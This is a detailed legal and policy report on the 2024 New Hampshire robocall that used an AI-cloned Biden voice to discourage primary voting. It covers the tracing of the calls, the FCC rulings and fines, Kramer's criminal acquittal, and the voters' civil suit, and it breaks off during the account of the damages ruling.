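# The 2024 New Hampshire Biden deepfake robocall as a precedent for election AI rules

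## The call and how it was traced, January and February 2024

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of phones in the state received a message in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, advising Democrats to save their vote for November. Biden had not recorded it. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had recently worked for one of Biden's challengers, wrote the script and paid a New Orleans magician to produce the voice with AI software. NBC News, in *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024), called it the first known malicious use of an AI-generated deepfake in an American political campaign. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered to show a person saying or doing something they did not.

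The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone and broadcast services, later fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, a phone company that carried many of the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. A state jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges, as NHPR reported in *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Every statute used in these proceedings was already in force when the calls were made, so the case is a fair test of how much AI-specific rules would add.

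Kramer combined voice cloning, a new technique, with caller ID spoofing, a much older one. Voice cloning uses AI software to produce speech that sounds like a particular real person. Spoofing makes a call display a number other than the caller's own. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids spoofing only when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Kramer delivered the cloned message by robocall, an automatically dialled call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. American campaigns use robocalls routinely.

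### A primary without delegates

The Democratic National Committee had moved the first primary of 2024 to South Carolina at Biden's request. New Hampshire law requires the state to vote first, so it held its primary on 23 January anyway, but Biden stayed off the ballot. As Sherman (2024) explained in *Fake Joe Biden robocall in New Hampshire tells Democrats not to vote*, the party declined to use the result to allocate delegates, the people who formally choose its nominee.

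Biden's supporters in New Hampshire asked voters to write in his name so that he would not lose by default. Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, was treasurer of Granite for America, a political committee promoting the write-in effort.

The dispute made the fake message telling people not to vote somewhat more plausible, because the national party had publicly disowned the primary and Biden had kept his own name off the ballot. Kramer later used the same dispute in his defence, calling the primary a meaningless straw poll.

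### From the order to the last call

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which imposed a civil penalty on Kramer, gives the fullest account of the operation. Kramer never contested it before the agency, so nobody tested its findings there. But the FCC built the timeline largely from his own emails and a recorded interview with him.

On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to make about 25,000 robocalls that Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a magician who dabbled in AI. Kramer had commissioned a clone of Senator Lindsey Graham's voice from Carpenter in September 2023, apparently for polling calls. Carpenter typed the new script into text-to-speech software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning start-up, and had sent back two versions by 10:13 a.m. He told NBC News that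 the work took under 20 minutes and cost him $1. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 through Venmo. According to Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024), Carpenter believed that Kramer worked for the Biden campaign and that the recording would spare Biden a trip to the studio.

That Saturday Kramer also sent Voice Broadcasting a list of likely Democratic voters, in a file whose title referred to the 2020 presidential primary. He wanted the calls to start at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday, finish by 8:45, and play to both people and answering machines.

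On Sunday he supplied Sullivan's mobile number to display as the caller ID. He had found her listed as treasurer in the write-in committee's federal filings. With his permission, Voice Broadcasting added a closing sentence, in a different voice, telling people to call that number if they wanted no more calls. By 7:12 p.m. the company had placed 9,581 calls, roughly 170 a minute if dialling began on schedule.

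The script used Biden's pet word "malarkey", which Kramer said gets people's attention, and asked listeners to "save your vote" for November. The word "save" implied, without stating outright, that a person who voted on Tuesday would lose the right to vote in the general election, and the FCC treated that implication as a false statement of fact. New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, corrected it the next day, stating in the state Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) that voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Other lines, including a claim that voting on Tuesday would help Republicans elect Donald Trump, were ordinary political persuasion, which a ban on false statements about voting procedure would have trouble covering.

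Kramer's calls passed through several companies before reaching voters. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corporation, a Texas company under the same ownership. Life passed the calls to originating providers, the phone companies that first put a call onto the public network. One of these, Lingo, originated 3,978 of the calls, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), in which the agency proposed Lingo's penalty.

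The originating provider is where American networks are supposed to catch spoofing. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, that company attaches a digital signature to each call, grading how far it vouches for the displayed number:

- An A-level attestation means that the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- A B-level attestation means that it knows the customer but has not verified the link.
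- A C-level attestation means that it has no relationship with whoever started the call, as when a call enters the country through an international gateway.

The signature travels with the call, and the recipient's phone company can consider it when deciding whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious. Lingo wrongly signed its share of the calls at A level, and the FCC later penalised it for doing so. The system deals only with the number and cannot check whether the voice on the line is real.

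### Following the calls back

Carpenter said in a sworn statement, which the FCC cited, that Kramer had told him nobody could trace the call because it was spoofed. Kramer was mistaken, because spoofing changes the caller ID the recipient sees, but each company that carries the call still knows which customer sent it the call.

The tracing began with Sullivan, whom a stranger phoned at about 6:17 p.m. on Sunday about a political call that had apparently come from her phone. By eight o'clock, she had received ten more calls. In *New Hampshire investigates a robocall that was made to sound like Biden*, Sullivan told Keith that she returned one of them and reached a woman who said Joe Biden had called her. On Monday morning Sullivan complained to the attorney general's office, which announced an investigation that day.

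Two call-monitoring services, YouMail and Nomorobo, helped the state find specific calls to trace. The Industry Traceback Group, the telephone industry's officially registered consortium for tracing calls, then identified Lingo as the originating provider for many of them, and Lingo identified Life as its customer.

Formella made those names public on 6 February, in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). He ordered Life to stop violating the state's voter suppression law. The FCC sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter the same day, and told other phone companies that they could refuse Lingo's traffic if Lingo failed to deal with illegal robocalls within 48 hours. A task force of state attorneys general also sent Life a warning. Lingo had already cut Life off. Tracy reported in *AG Identifies Texas Firms Linked To AI Robocalls Purporting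 To Be Biden* that Formella described Life and its owner, Walter Monk, as the source of the calls, but could not yet give a motive.

In its answer to an FCC subpoena, Life identified Voice Broadcasting as the user of its equipment and Kramer as Voice Broadcasting's client. The FCC dates that answer to 7 February, so investigators seem to have known Kramer's name about two weeks before the public did.

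The public learned this on 23 February, when NBC News published Carpenter's story, backed by text messages, call logs and payment records. Two days later Kramer admitted commissioning the call, in a statement reported in Axios's *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall*. He said Life had not known the content before delivery. But Voice Broadcasting, Life's sister company, had received the audio file and added a sentence to it.

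Reporters found out who produced the voice, how, for how much, and what Kramer did afterwards to keep it quiet. Phone records don't show any of that, but they led to Kramer as the man who ordered the calls, without anyone having to analyse the voice.

### Attributing the voice to ElevenLabs

Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection, made the first detailed technical case for the audio's source. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024) describes how the company cut the 39-second recording into 155 segments and compared them with the output of 122 text-to-speech systems. Pindrop put the likelihood that the audio came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components at 99%. It calculated that figure with its own proprietary model and published it in a post advertising the product.

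ElevenLabs's own detection tool performed badly on the audio that voters heard. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*, ran the phone recording through the tool and got a 2% likelihood that it was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. The tool gave 84% for a version that Pindrop had cleaned up. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher at the University at Buffalo, used the same tool on a copy of the recording and concluded that ElevenLabs was the likely source.

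On 6 February Formella still could not confirm the attribution to ElevenLabs. Carpenter's disclosure largely settled it, because he demonstrated his method to reporters and handed over what he said was the original file. The FCC later stated as fact that he had used ElevenLabs, citing Pindrop and NBC.

ElevenLabs would not comment publicly on the incident. A person familiar with the matter told Murphy and colleagues that the company had traced the recording to a user and suspended the account. Carpenter showed NBC a notice closing his account for "unusual activity". ElevenLabs' published policy allowed clones of politicians where the parody was obvious. The company also required a credit card for cloning, which gave it some means of identifying him.

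### How many calls, and to what effect

The published call counts range from 5,000 to 25,000, partly because they measure different things. Kramer estimated 25,000 calls when he placed the order, before he had sent a list. In his public statement he cited 5,000 likely Democratic voters, and he gave investigators the same number. He may have been counting people rather than calls, or guessing. Nomorobo's early estimate was 5,000 to 25,000 calls.

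The figure of 9,581 calls is the best available because it comes from Life's own response to the FCC. It counts calls placed, not messages heard, and includes Lingo's 3,978. In May 2024, however, shortly before the FCC released its notice, Lingo disclosed that it had actually signed 13,235 calls from Life displaying the spoofed number, which is more than Life's entire total. Repeat attempts to the same phones might explain the gap, but the FCC had no time to examine the new figure and left it out of its calculation.

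Evidence of the effect on voters is anecdotal. Gail Huntley, a 73-year-old Democrat, told Swenson and Weissert (*‘What a bunch of malarkey’*, 2024) that she thought the voice was Biden's and at first assumed someone had taken his words out of context. She soon decided the call was a scam because the message made no sense, and she still planned to write him in. The fake was good enough for a phone call, although Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told the same reporters that its quality was relatively low.

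Biden won with more than 79,000 write-in votes, according to NHPR's *How write-in votes broke down in the 2024 NH primary* (2024). That was about 64% of the total and nearly 55,000 more than the runner-up, Representative Dean Phillips. The calls could not have changed the winner even if each had cost Biden a vote. Kramer has cited the margin as a reason to doubt that he suppressed turnout at all, but a candidate can win easily even when some of his supporters stay home.

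### The "wake-up call"

Kramer says he wanted to alarm the country about AI. *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (Ramer, 2024) reports his claim that he had made a New Year's resolution to act because regulators were too slow, and his boast that about $500 had bought $5 million worth of media coverage. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. He told investigators that he picked Sullivan's number because he knew she "would blow it up", and someone who wanted the calls to pass unnoticed would hardly have directed complaints to the write-in campaign's treasurer. But he also told them he wanted a local number because people are more likely to answer one, which suggests he wanted the message to get through.

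Kramer's work for Phillips's campaign was another possible motive. The campaign had paid him $259,946 in December and January for work that included getting Phillips onto ballots in other states. It denied any part in the call, NBC News found no evidence that the campaign had directed him, and Kramer has always said that he acted alone.

Kramer's conduct afterwards is harder to reconcile with a public-spirited demonstration. On the Monday morning he texted Carpenter a link to a news story about the call with the message "Shhhhhhh", and Carpenter says Kramer asked him to delete their emails. Ramer reported in *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* that prosecutors later told the jury Kramer had invented a client's name when writing to one of the companies involved, and had used his father's account to hide the payment. Kramer said he used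 the account because his father kept track of the app payments to his canvassers.

Kramer telephoned Sullivan months later to explain himself, but she testified that she did not believe him, according to the Associated Press' *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). Kramer maintains that he meant to stay silent only until after the South Carolina primary in late February. Carpenter went public the day before that primary, so nobody can know whether Kramer would have come forward. A planned delay would explain his silence, but not the deleted emails, which were the best record of how easily he had arranged the robocall.

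## The FCC's ruling on AI voices and its two penalties, 2024 to 2026

The FCC was already asking how its robocall rules applied to AI when Kramer placed his order. It had opened an inquiry on 16 November 2023, and wrote in the opening notice that voice cloning appeared to fall under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), the main federal law against unwanted robocalls. On 16 January 2024, five days before the New Hampshire calls, 26 state attorneys general wrote in to agree. The calls therefore probably sped up a decision the agency would have reached anyway. The commissioners adopted it unanimously on 2 February and released it on 8 February as *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024).

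The decision was a declaratory ruling, which states how an existing law applies and does not create a new rule. In principle, the FCC's reading of the TCPA therefore already applied on the night of Kramer's calls.

### Why a cloned voice is "artificial"

Under the TCPA, a caller who uses "an artificial or prerecorded voice" to deliver a message needs the prior express consent of the person called, except in an emergency or when an exemption applies. Congress defined neither kind of voice. The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. It cited *Trim v. Reward Zone*, a 2023 decision in which a federal appeals court described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence". That case concerned text messages, so the judges made the remark in passing. The FCC added that a call playing AI audio made in advance also uses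 a prerecorded voice.

The FCC decided that these restrictions also cover AI that holds a conversation, though a company might argue that such software is equivalent to a live agent, whose calls are not covered. It applied its reasoning from a 2020 decision on soundboards, systems that let a human agent listen to the call and choose which recorded phrases to play. In that decision, it found that the agent's presence did not take the call outside the statute. Nobody who commented on the inquiry opposed these conclusions.

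Kramer's call was much easier to classify because it was a fixed recording, which the TCPA covered as a prerecorded voice however he had produced it. The FCC had already used the Act against a voter suppression scheme that involved no cloning, when it fined the political operatives John Burkman and Jacob Wohl $5,134,000 in 2023 for robocalls they had sent in 2020. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks cited that case in his statement on the ruling, though he thought AI made such schemes more believable.

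The ruling confirmed that callers using AI voices have the same duties as other robocallers. They need consent, in writing for telemarketing, and must state at the start of the message who is responsible for the call. Advertising calls must also offer a way to opt out. These rules do not require callers to disclose that a voice is AI-generated, but the FCC proposed such a requirement later in 2024.

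Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC, emphasised that state attorneys general could now pursue the people behind such calls and seek damages. They already had that power over calls with artificial voices, so the ruling made it more certain that the power covered cloned voices. Companies that break the TCPA also risk lawsuits from consumers, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *FCC Rules AI Generated Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA*. New Hampshire voters later won damages from Kramer partly under that Act.

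### Not a ban on AI robocalls

Many people nevertheless concluded that the FCC had outlawed AI robocalls. Rosenworcel encouraged the idea a week before the ruling, when she announced a proposal to "make AI voice-generated robocalls illegal", a phrase that the law firm Cooley quoted in *FCC* (2024). Her statement with the ruling was more careful and included the exception for callers who have consent. Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm, corrected the press coverage in *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024), explaining that the ruling does not ban the use of AI.

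A campaign can therefore send a message in a cloned voice to people who have agreed to receive its robocalls. *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*, a Congressional Research Service overview for members of Congress, lists political messages among the legal uses of robocalls. Political callers generally need consent to play a recorded or artificial voice to a mobile phone, but FCC rules in force in January 2024 let noncommercial callers make up to three such calls to a home landline in any 30-day period without consent.

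That exemption weakens the case for treating the ruling as the answer to the New Hampshire robocall. Some of Kramer's calls may have gone to landlines, where the lack of consent alone might not have made them illegal, though he would still have broken the rule requiring callers to identify themselves. The consent rule protects people from unwanted calls regardless of whether the message is true, so a deceptive message can also fall within an exemption.

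### Kramer's $6 million penalty

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, so it did not need its new ruling. It had to show that he knowingly caused phones to display misleading or inaccurate caller ID, and that he did so with one of the intentions the Act lists. The first part was straightforward because Kramer had described putting Sullivan's number in the message as "a deliberate move by me" in an interview quoted in the FCC's forfeiture order.

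To assess intent to defraud, the FCC used the elements of fraud from American case law: a false statement about an important fact, knowledge that the statement was false, and an intention to deceive. A fraud victim suing for damages must also show that he relied on the falsehood. The FCC does not require this in spoofing cases, so it did not have to find a voter who had stayed home because of the call.

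The FCC found three falsehoods in the robocall. The message implied that Biden had recorded it and that voting in the primary would prevent people from voting in November, and it told listeners they could stop further calls by phoning Sullivan's number. Kramer knew that all three claims were false.

The FCC also found an intent to cause harm, which would have met the Act's intent requirement by itself. It concluded that Kramer wanted to talk voters out of voting and expected people to call Sullivan back. In earlier cases, the agency had treated unwanted return calls to the owner of a spoofed number as a harm under the Act.

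Only one of the three falsehoods involved the cloned voice, and a human impressionist could have told it just as well. The FCC acknowledged that a spoofing violation does not depend on what the caller says, although it treated the clone as further evidence of Kramer's intent. The false number brought Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act. If he had displayed his own number, he could have sent the same voters the same fake Biden message without violating that law, and the FCC would have had to rely on the TCPA.

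The FCC could have fined Kramer up to $14,067 for each spoofed call. It started from $1,000 per call, its usual figure in mass-spoofing cases, and doubled that because he had acted intentionally and egregiously and had caused substantial harm. It said his misuse of AI to deceive voters also justified a larger penalty "as a matter of justice", but it did not set a separate amount for the use of AI.

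Staff then verified that 3,000 of the 9,581 calls had displayed Sullivan's number. At $2,000 each, those calls came to $6 million. Applying that rate to all the calls would have produced about $19.2 million. The FCC said that checking each call can take a long time and that a subset is enough to punish and deter, so the final figure partly reflects administrative convenience.

Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented from the order, which the FCC released on 30 September 2024. Two other commissioners attached statements to the order, but he did not publish his reasons with it.

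### Lingo's signatures

The case against Lingo concerned the A-level signatures it put on 3,978 of Kramer's calls. With those signatures, Lingo vouched for a nonexistent link between its customer, Life, and Sullivan's number.

In February 2024, Lingo told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently" signed Life's calls at A level. In March, it said that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Its evidence was a one-page form, drafted by Lingo and dated 2 July 2021, on which Life had ticked a box promising to identify its own customers and to have a verified association with any number it used. According to the FCC's May 2024 notice, Lingo had signed every call from Life at A level based on that form.

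The FCC found that a blanket form could not satisfy the standard, because it left all the checking to the customer. Lingo's defence had some basis, since the industry's technical standard includes a business agreement among its examples of how a phone company may verify a customer's right to a number. But the FCC's argument is stronger on the facts, because the agreement with Life contained nothing about Sullivan's number and Lingo had no evidence that Life was checking anything.

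The FCC had never fined a company for a wrong signature, so it had no standard amount to apply. It borrowed the base amount of $1,000 per call from its spoofing cases, reasoning that a false signature makes spoofing more effective. It multiplied that by 2,000 verified calls to reach a proposed penalty of $2 million. The FCC chose not to raise the penalty but warned that it might do so in future cases.

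Brendan Carr and Simington, the two Republican commissioners, supported the notice against Lingo only with reservations. Carr had approved the notice against Kramer, but he pointed out that the FCC was accusing Lingo of applying the signature system badly, not of ignoring it. He worried about "rulemaking through enforcement", in which an agency announces a new duty by punishing someone for not having met it. Simington thought Lingo had probably complied with the industry's standards, since the FCC had never said how much checking was enough. He argued that other phone companies now knew a one-page form was not enough but had no idea what would be. He accepted that urgent cases might justify the approach if the FCC immediately began writing a clear rule.

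No court considered that objection, because Lingo settled on 21 August 2024. It agreed to pay $1 million, half the proposed sum, and to adopt a compliance plan. The plan required it to find out more about its customers and the companies sending it calls, and to follow strict procedures for signing calls. Rosenworcel said in September that Lingo had paid.

The settlement may do more than Kramer's fine to stop similar calls, because a phone company carries many other people's calls. Nobody knows whether correct signatures would have stopped the Biden calls, since other companies could still have delivered them with the weaker B-level signature. The FCC was inconsistent, writing in one passage that better checks could potentially have limited the damage and in another that Lingo would likely have discovered the hoax.

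### What the fine on Kramer is worth

Kramer emailed the FCC in May 2024 to confirm that he had received its proposed penalty, but he neither contested nor paid it. The final order gave him 30 days to pay, after which the agency could refer the matter to the Justice Department.

AT&T and Verizon later tested the legal force of such orders. The FCC had ordered them to pay roughly $57 million and $47 million, respectively, for failing to protect customers' location data. Both paid, then argued that the agency had denied them the jury trial guaranteed by the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution. On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court rejected that argument by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026).

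The FCC kept its procedure, but only because its forfeiture orders are not binding. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that a company or person who receives one may do nothing. The recipient owes no interest or penalty for not paying, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid order against them in its other proceedings. To collect the money, the Justice Department must sue and prove the violation again at a new trial, where the recipient can insist on a jury and the court gives the FCC's findings no weight. The government had argued much the same in its own defence, conceding in its brief that a party "may lawfully decline to pay" (Department of Justice, 2026).

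The decision applies to Kramer because the FCC used the same procedure against him. His $6 million penalty allows the Justice Department to sue him, but it is not yet a collectible debt.

The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, until about 30 September 2029. No suit against Kramer had come to light by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more people may now refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government sues. The department may also decide that a case is not worth the resources, even where the FCC has found a violation.

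In a suit against Kramer, the government would have strong evidence, including his own emails and recorded interview, and he has never denied arranging the calls. It would also face a lower standard of proof than New Hampshire's prosecutors did in the criminal trial that ended in his acquittal. Intent would be the hard part to prove, because a second jury might also accept that he meant the calls as a warning about AI.

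The government got further in enforcing a fine against Scott Rhodes. In 2021 the FCC fined him $9.9 million for racist robocalls that he had sent to several states in 2018 under spoofed local numbers. It charged $2,000 for each of 4,959 calls, the same formula it later applied to Kramer. Rhodes did not pay, so the Justice Department sued him, and a federal court in Montana entered judgment for the full amount. The government can now enforce the debt against his property, although he may not have the money. Rhodes used no AI, and the government won without relying on the 2024 ruling.

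### How strong the ruling is now

The declaratory ruling has also lost some of its legal force. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA in civil suits under the Act. The case concerned advertising faxes, which the Act also restricts. The FCC had decided that the restriction did not cover faxes received through online services, and a trial judge had treated that view as binding. Judges must now interpret the statute themselves, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

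A court could therefore disagree with the FCC about AI voices. It is unlikely to do so for a call like Kramer's, because a judge can conclude from the words of the Act that a recording of a cloned voice is still a recording. Disagreement is more likely over conversational AI, which composes its replies during the call. No recording exists beforehand, so the case would depend on the meaning of "artificial". The FCC's reading of that word is the natural one, but a company that wants to use such software can now argue for a different one.

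The FCC can also relax the consent requirement. On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes, asked it to let callers send noncommercial political messages to mobile phones in an artificial or prerecorded voice, including an AI-generated one, without prior consent. The agency invited comments four days later in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), without taking a position. It set a final deadline of 19 October for replies, about two weeks before the midterm elections.

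The request shows that the ruling has little to do with deception. If the FCC granted it in full, a campaign could send an AI-voiced message to mobile phones across a state without first getting recipients' consent, whether the voice belonged to its own candidate or imitated an opponent. Club for Growth did not ask the FCC to waive the rule that callers identify themselves. The ban on malicious spoofing, which the FCC used against Kramer, would also remain, so a caller who copied his methods would still be breaking the law.

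## The criminal acquittal and the civil judgment, 2024 to 2025

New Hampshire announced criminal charges against Kramer on 23 May 2024, the same day the FCC announced its proposed fines. Grand juries in four counties had indicted him on 26 counts, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). For each of 13 named voters who had received the call, he faced one felony count of voter suppression and one misdemeanour count of impersonating a candidate. Five of the voters lived in Rockingham County, three each in Belknap and Grafton, and two in Merrimack. NHPR's *Political operative linked to AI Biden robocalls facing charges in NH* (2024) also reports 26 counts. Later reports mention 22 because prosecutors tried Kramer on 11 counts of each kind, in a single trial that combined the county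 cases.

### Two statutes that do not mention AI

New Hampshire's voter suppression law, RSA 659:40, III, forbids a person to knowingly attempt to prevent or deter someone from voting on "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds or information". An attempt is enough, so prosecutors did not need to find a voter who had stayed home. They had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Kramer knowingly tried to keep people from voting and used deception to do it. The charges alleged that he had disguised the source of the call, used an artificial version of a candidate's voice, or given misleading information, so the state could have made its case without the cloned voice.

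The impersonation law, RSA 666:7-a, fitted the facts less well. It applies to a person who places a telephone call and during it "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". Kramer had neither dialled the calls nor spoken on them, so the state alleged that he was legally accountable for what others did on his behalf. The state also had to persuade jurors that Biden, who had kept his name off the ballot, was a candidate.

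Each felony carried up to seven years in prison and each misdemeanour up to one, so Kramer faced a theoretical maximum of 88 years.

### The trial in Belknap County

Before the trial, prosecutors asked Judge Elizabeth Leonard to stop Kramer from arguing that the primary was a meaningless straw poll. She refused in March 2025. Ramer reported that she thought the national party's actions, and Kramer's understanding of them, were relevant to his motive and intent. She did accept as fact that the state had held a presidential primary, as defined by law, on 23 January 2024. The jurors would hear this but did not have to agree.

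The Democratic National Committee had used the word "meaningless" before Kramer did. In a letter dated 5 January 2024, it told the state party to educate the public that the vote was non-binding and "meaningless". Attorney General Formella replied three days later that telling voters this broke the state's voter suppression laws, and ordered the committee to stop. The Coolidge Reagan Foundation (2024), a free-speech nonprofit, recounted the exchange in a brief in the later civil case. The exchange was awkward for the state, which had accused the national party of the same offence over a similar message but had prosecuted only Kramer. The party, however, had stated its position under its own name.

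The trial opened on 5 June 2025. Kramer's lawyer, Thomas Reid, called the robocall "opinion and commentary" on the party's treatment of New Hampshire and argued that it never told anyone not to vote. The first half-dozen prosecution witnesses disagreed. "How else would one take it?" asked Theodore Bosen, a retired lawyer who had received the call. Prosecutors also argued that the steps Kramer had taken to hide his part in the calls proved he knew the calls were wrong.

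The defence called New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, whose office oversees elections. Litterst reports in *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial of man accused* that Scanlan said the primary is designed to elect delegates to the national convention, and that the national party decides whether to accept them. His testimony supported both the state's position that the primary had a legal purpose and Kramer's position that the party could ignore the result.

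Kramer testified on 11 June and repeated that he had wanted to warn the country about AI. He said voters were already disenfranchised when the calls went out. The Associated Press reported that when he was asked whether he had done anything illegal, he answered, "I'm positive I did not." He also took credit for AI regulations that several states had since adopted.

On 13 June the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, wrote that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, but that is an inference from the verdict, and their reasons are unknown. On the felony counts, they may have doubted that the law covered the primary, or that Kramer was trying to deter voters. They could have rejected both arguments and still acquitted him of impersonation, because Biden was not a declared candidate and the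 message never gave his name.

The acquittal did not establish that New Hampshire's laws fail to cover cloned voices, because a jury's verdict does not interpret a statute. Prosecutors could bring the same charges over another robocall. They would probably have a stronger case in a general election, where nobody could describe the vote as a straw poll and the person imitated would normally be on the ballot.

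### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, a national organisation that promotes voting, had sued in federal court on 14 March 2024, together with its New Hampshire branch and three voters: Nancy Marashio, James Fieseher and Patricia Gingrich. The timeline published by Free Speech For People, a legal group that represented them, shows that the suit first named Kramer, Lingo and Life. The plaintiffs added Voice Broadcasting in May. They made four claims:

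- Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 forbids anyone to intimidate, threaten or coerce a person for voting, or to attempt to do so.
- The TCPA restricts calls that play an artificial or prerecorded voice.
- RSA 664:14-a requires a prerecorded political message to state within 30 seconds whom it is for and who paid for it.
- RSA 664:14-b forbids knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a campaign call, including by displaying a false number.

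Life and Voice Broadcasting asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Steven McAuliffe of the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire refused on 26 March 2025 (*Order*, 2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could plausibly support a claim.

The hardest question was whether Kramer's message could count as intimidation, since it contained no explicit threat. McAuliffe found an implied threat in "save your vote", which suggested that voting in the primary would cancel or dilute a person's vote in November. He relied heavily on a New York case about the 2020 robocalls for which the FCC had fined Burkman and Wohl. The court there had decided that intimidation includes any message that a reasonable recipient, knowing the context, would take as a threat of injury, physical or not, meant to deter voting. Kramer's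 message was milder than the New York one, which had warned of legal, economic and physical consequences of voting by mail.

McAuliffe also said the claim that voting would help elect Trump was a threat. That part of his reasoning is weak, because campaigns constantly tell voters that a particular choice will help the other side.

The US Justice Department had already argued for a broad reading of section 11(b) in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024), a brief giving the federal government's view of the law in a case between other parties. It argued that robocalls can violate the section if a reasonable voter would find them intimidating, and that plaintiffs need not prove that the caller had a particular motive or that anyone changed their plans. The department took no position on whether Kramer's call met the test. Its press release, *Justice Department Files Statement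 of Interest Supporting Private Parties’ Right*, listed the factors a court should weigh, including the call's deceptive features, its timing and the group it targeted.

The Coolidge Reagan Foundation argued in its brief that the message was deceptive at worst, and that deception is not a threat. Other provisions of federal voting law deal separately with false statements, which suggests that Congress did not mean section 11(b) to cover them. The foundation cited a New York court's finding that tricking people over their absentee ballots was not coercion. It also said the robocall could be read more innocently, as an opinion that Democrats should not bother with the primary because their votes would matter more in November. The First Amendment protects the right to express that opinion.

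This is the best argument against McAuliffe's ruling, which does not discuss the First Amendment. But the innocent reading is hard to reconcile with the word "save". Skipping a primary saves a vote for November only if a person cannot vote in both elections, and the message used the president's voice to make that suggestion believable. The argument would be much stronger for a fake that only gave the wrong polling date, because it would deceive voters without frightening them.

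The foundation also adopted Kramer's straw-poll defence, calling the primary a "legal nullity" because it selected no delegates. That argument is less convincing, because the Voting Rights Act's definition of voting covers "any primary". The foundation's reading would also let a party remove voters' federal protection by refusing to recognise the result.

### Voters who were not fooled

All three voters had realised that the call was fake, and they all voted. The companies argued that the voters had therefore suffered no injury and lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. McAuliffe disagreed because section 11(b) also forbids attempts, so a "clumsy and unsuccessful" effort to suppress someone's vote could still break the law.

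The League's own standing was less clear. In 2024 the Supreme Court had ruled that an organisation cannot gain standing just by spending money to oppose something it dislikes. McAuliffe accepted that the robocalls had directly disrupted the League's work of advising voters. But when the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire refused a preliminary injunction the next day, he wrote that the complaint showed this "plausibly (if barely)".

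The companies responded to the TCPA claim by invoking the exemption for political robocalls to landlines, where all three voters had received the message. McAuliffe did not decide whether the exemption applied, because even exempt calls must include an automated way to opt out, and a toll-free number when they reach an answering machine. Kramer's message invited people to press two, then gave them Sullivan's mobile number, which McAuliffe found plainly inadequate. The claim survived because of that defective opt-out. McAuliffe mentioned the FCC's position on AI voices only in a footnote.

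### Settlements with the three companies

Lingo settled, and the plaintiffs agreed to dismiss their claims against it on the day McAuliffe issued his order. Life and Voice Broadcasting settled in May 2025. They acknowledged in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters", in violation of section 11(b). They paid no damages under the judgment, and each side covered its own legal costs.

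The two companies agreed to change how they work. An employee must listen to each recorded message before calling begins. Clients must sign a statement for every number they want to display, and software must check that the number belongs to the client. If a campaign uses spoofed numbers or intimidates voters, the companies must drop the client without a refund and alert the authorities.

An employee who listens to the recordings can catch a deceptive message, which STIR/SHAKEN signatures cannot do. The employee does not need to recognise a cloned voice, because a message in which the president tells his own supporters not to vote is suspicious enough to justify calling his campaign.

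### How the court reached $22,500

Kramer never answered the lawsuit and apparently tried to avoid being served. The court recorded his default on 29 August 2024. A defendant in default is treated as admitting the facts alleged in the complaint, but the judge must still decide whether those facts amount to a violation.

Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc, who recommends decisions to the district judge, held a hearing on 9 September 2025, which Kramer did not attend. She found him liable on all four claims in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), dated 17 October. McAuliffe had written in March that the alleged facts would violate the Voting Rights Act "if proved at trial". There was no trial, so Saint-Marc's finding rested on Kramer's default rather than on proof.

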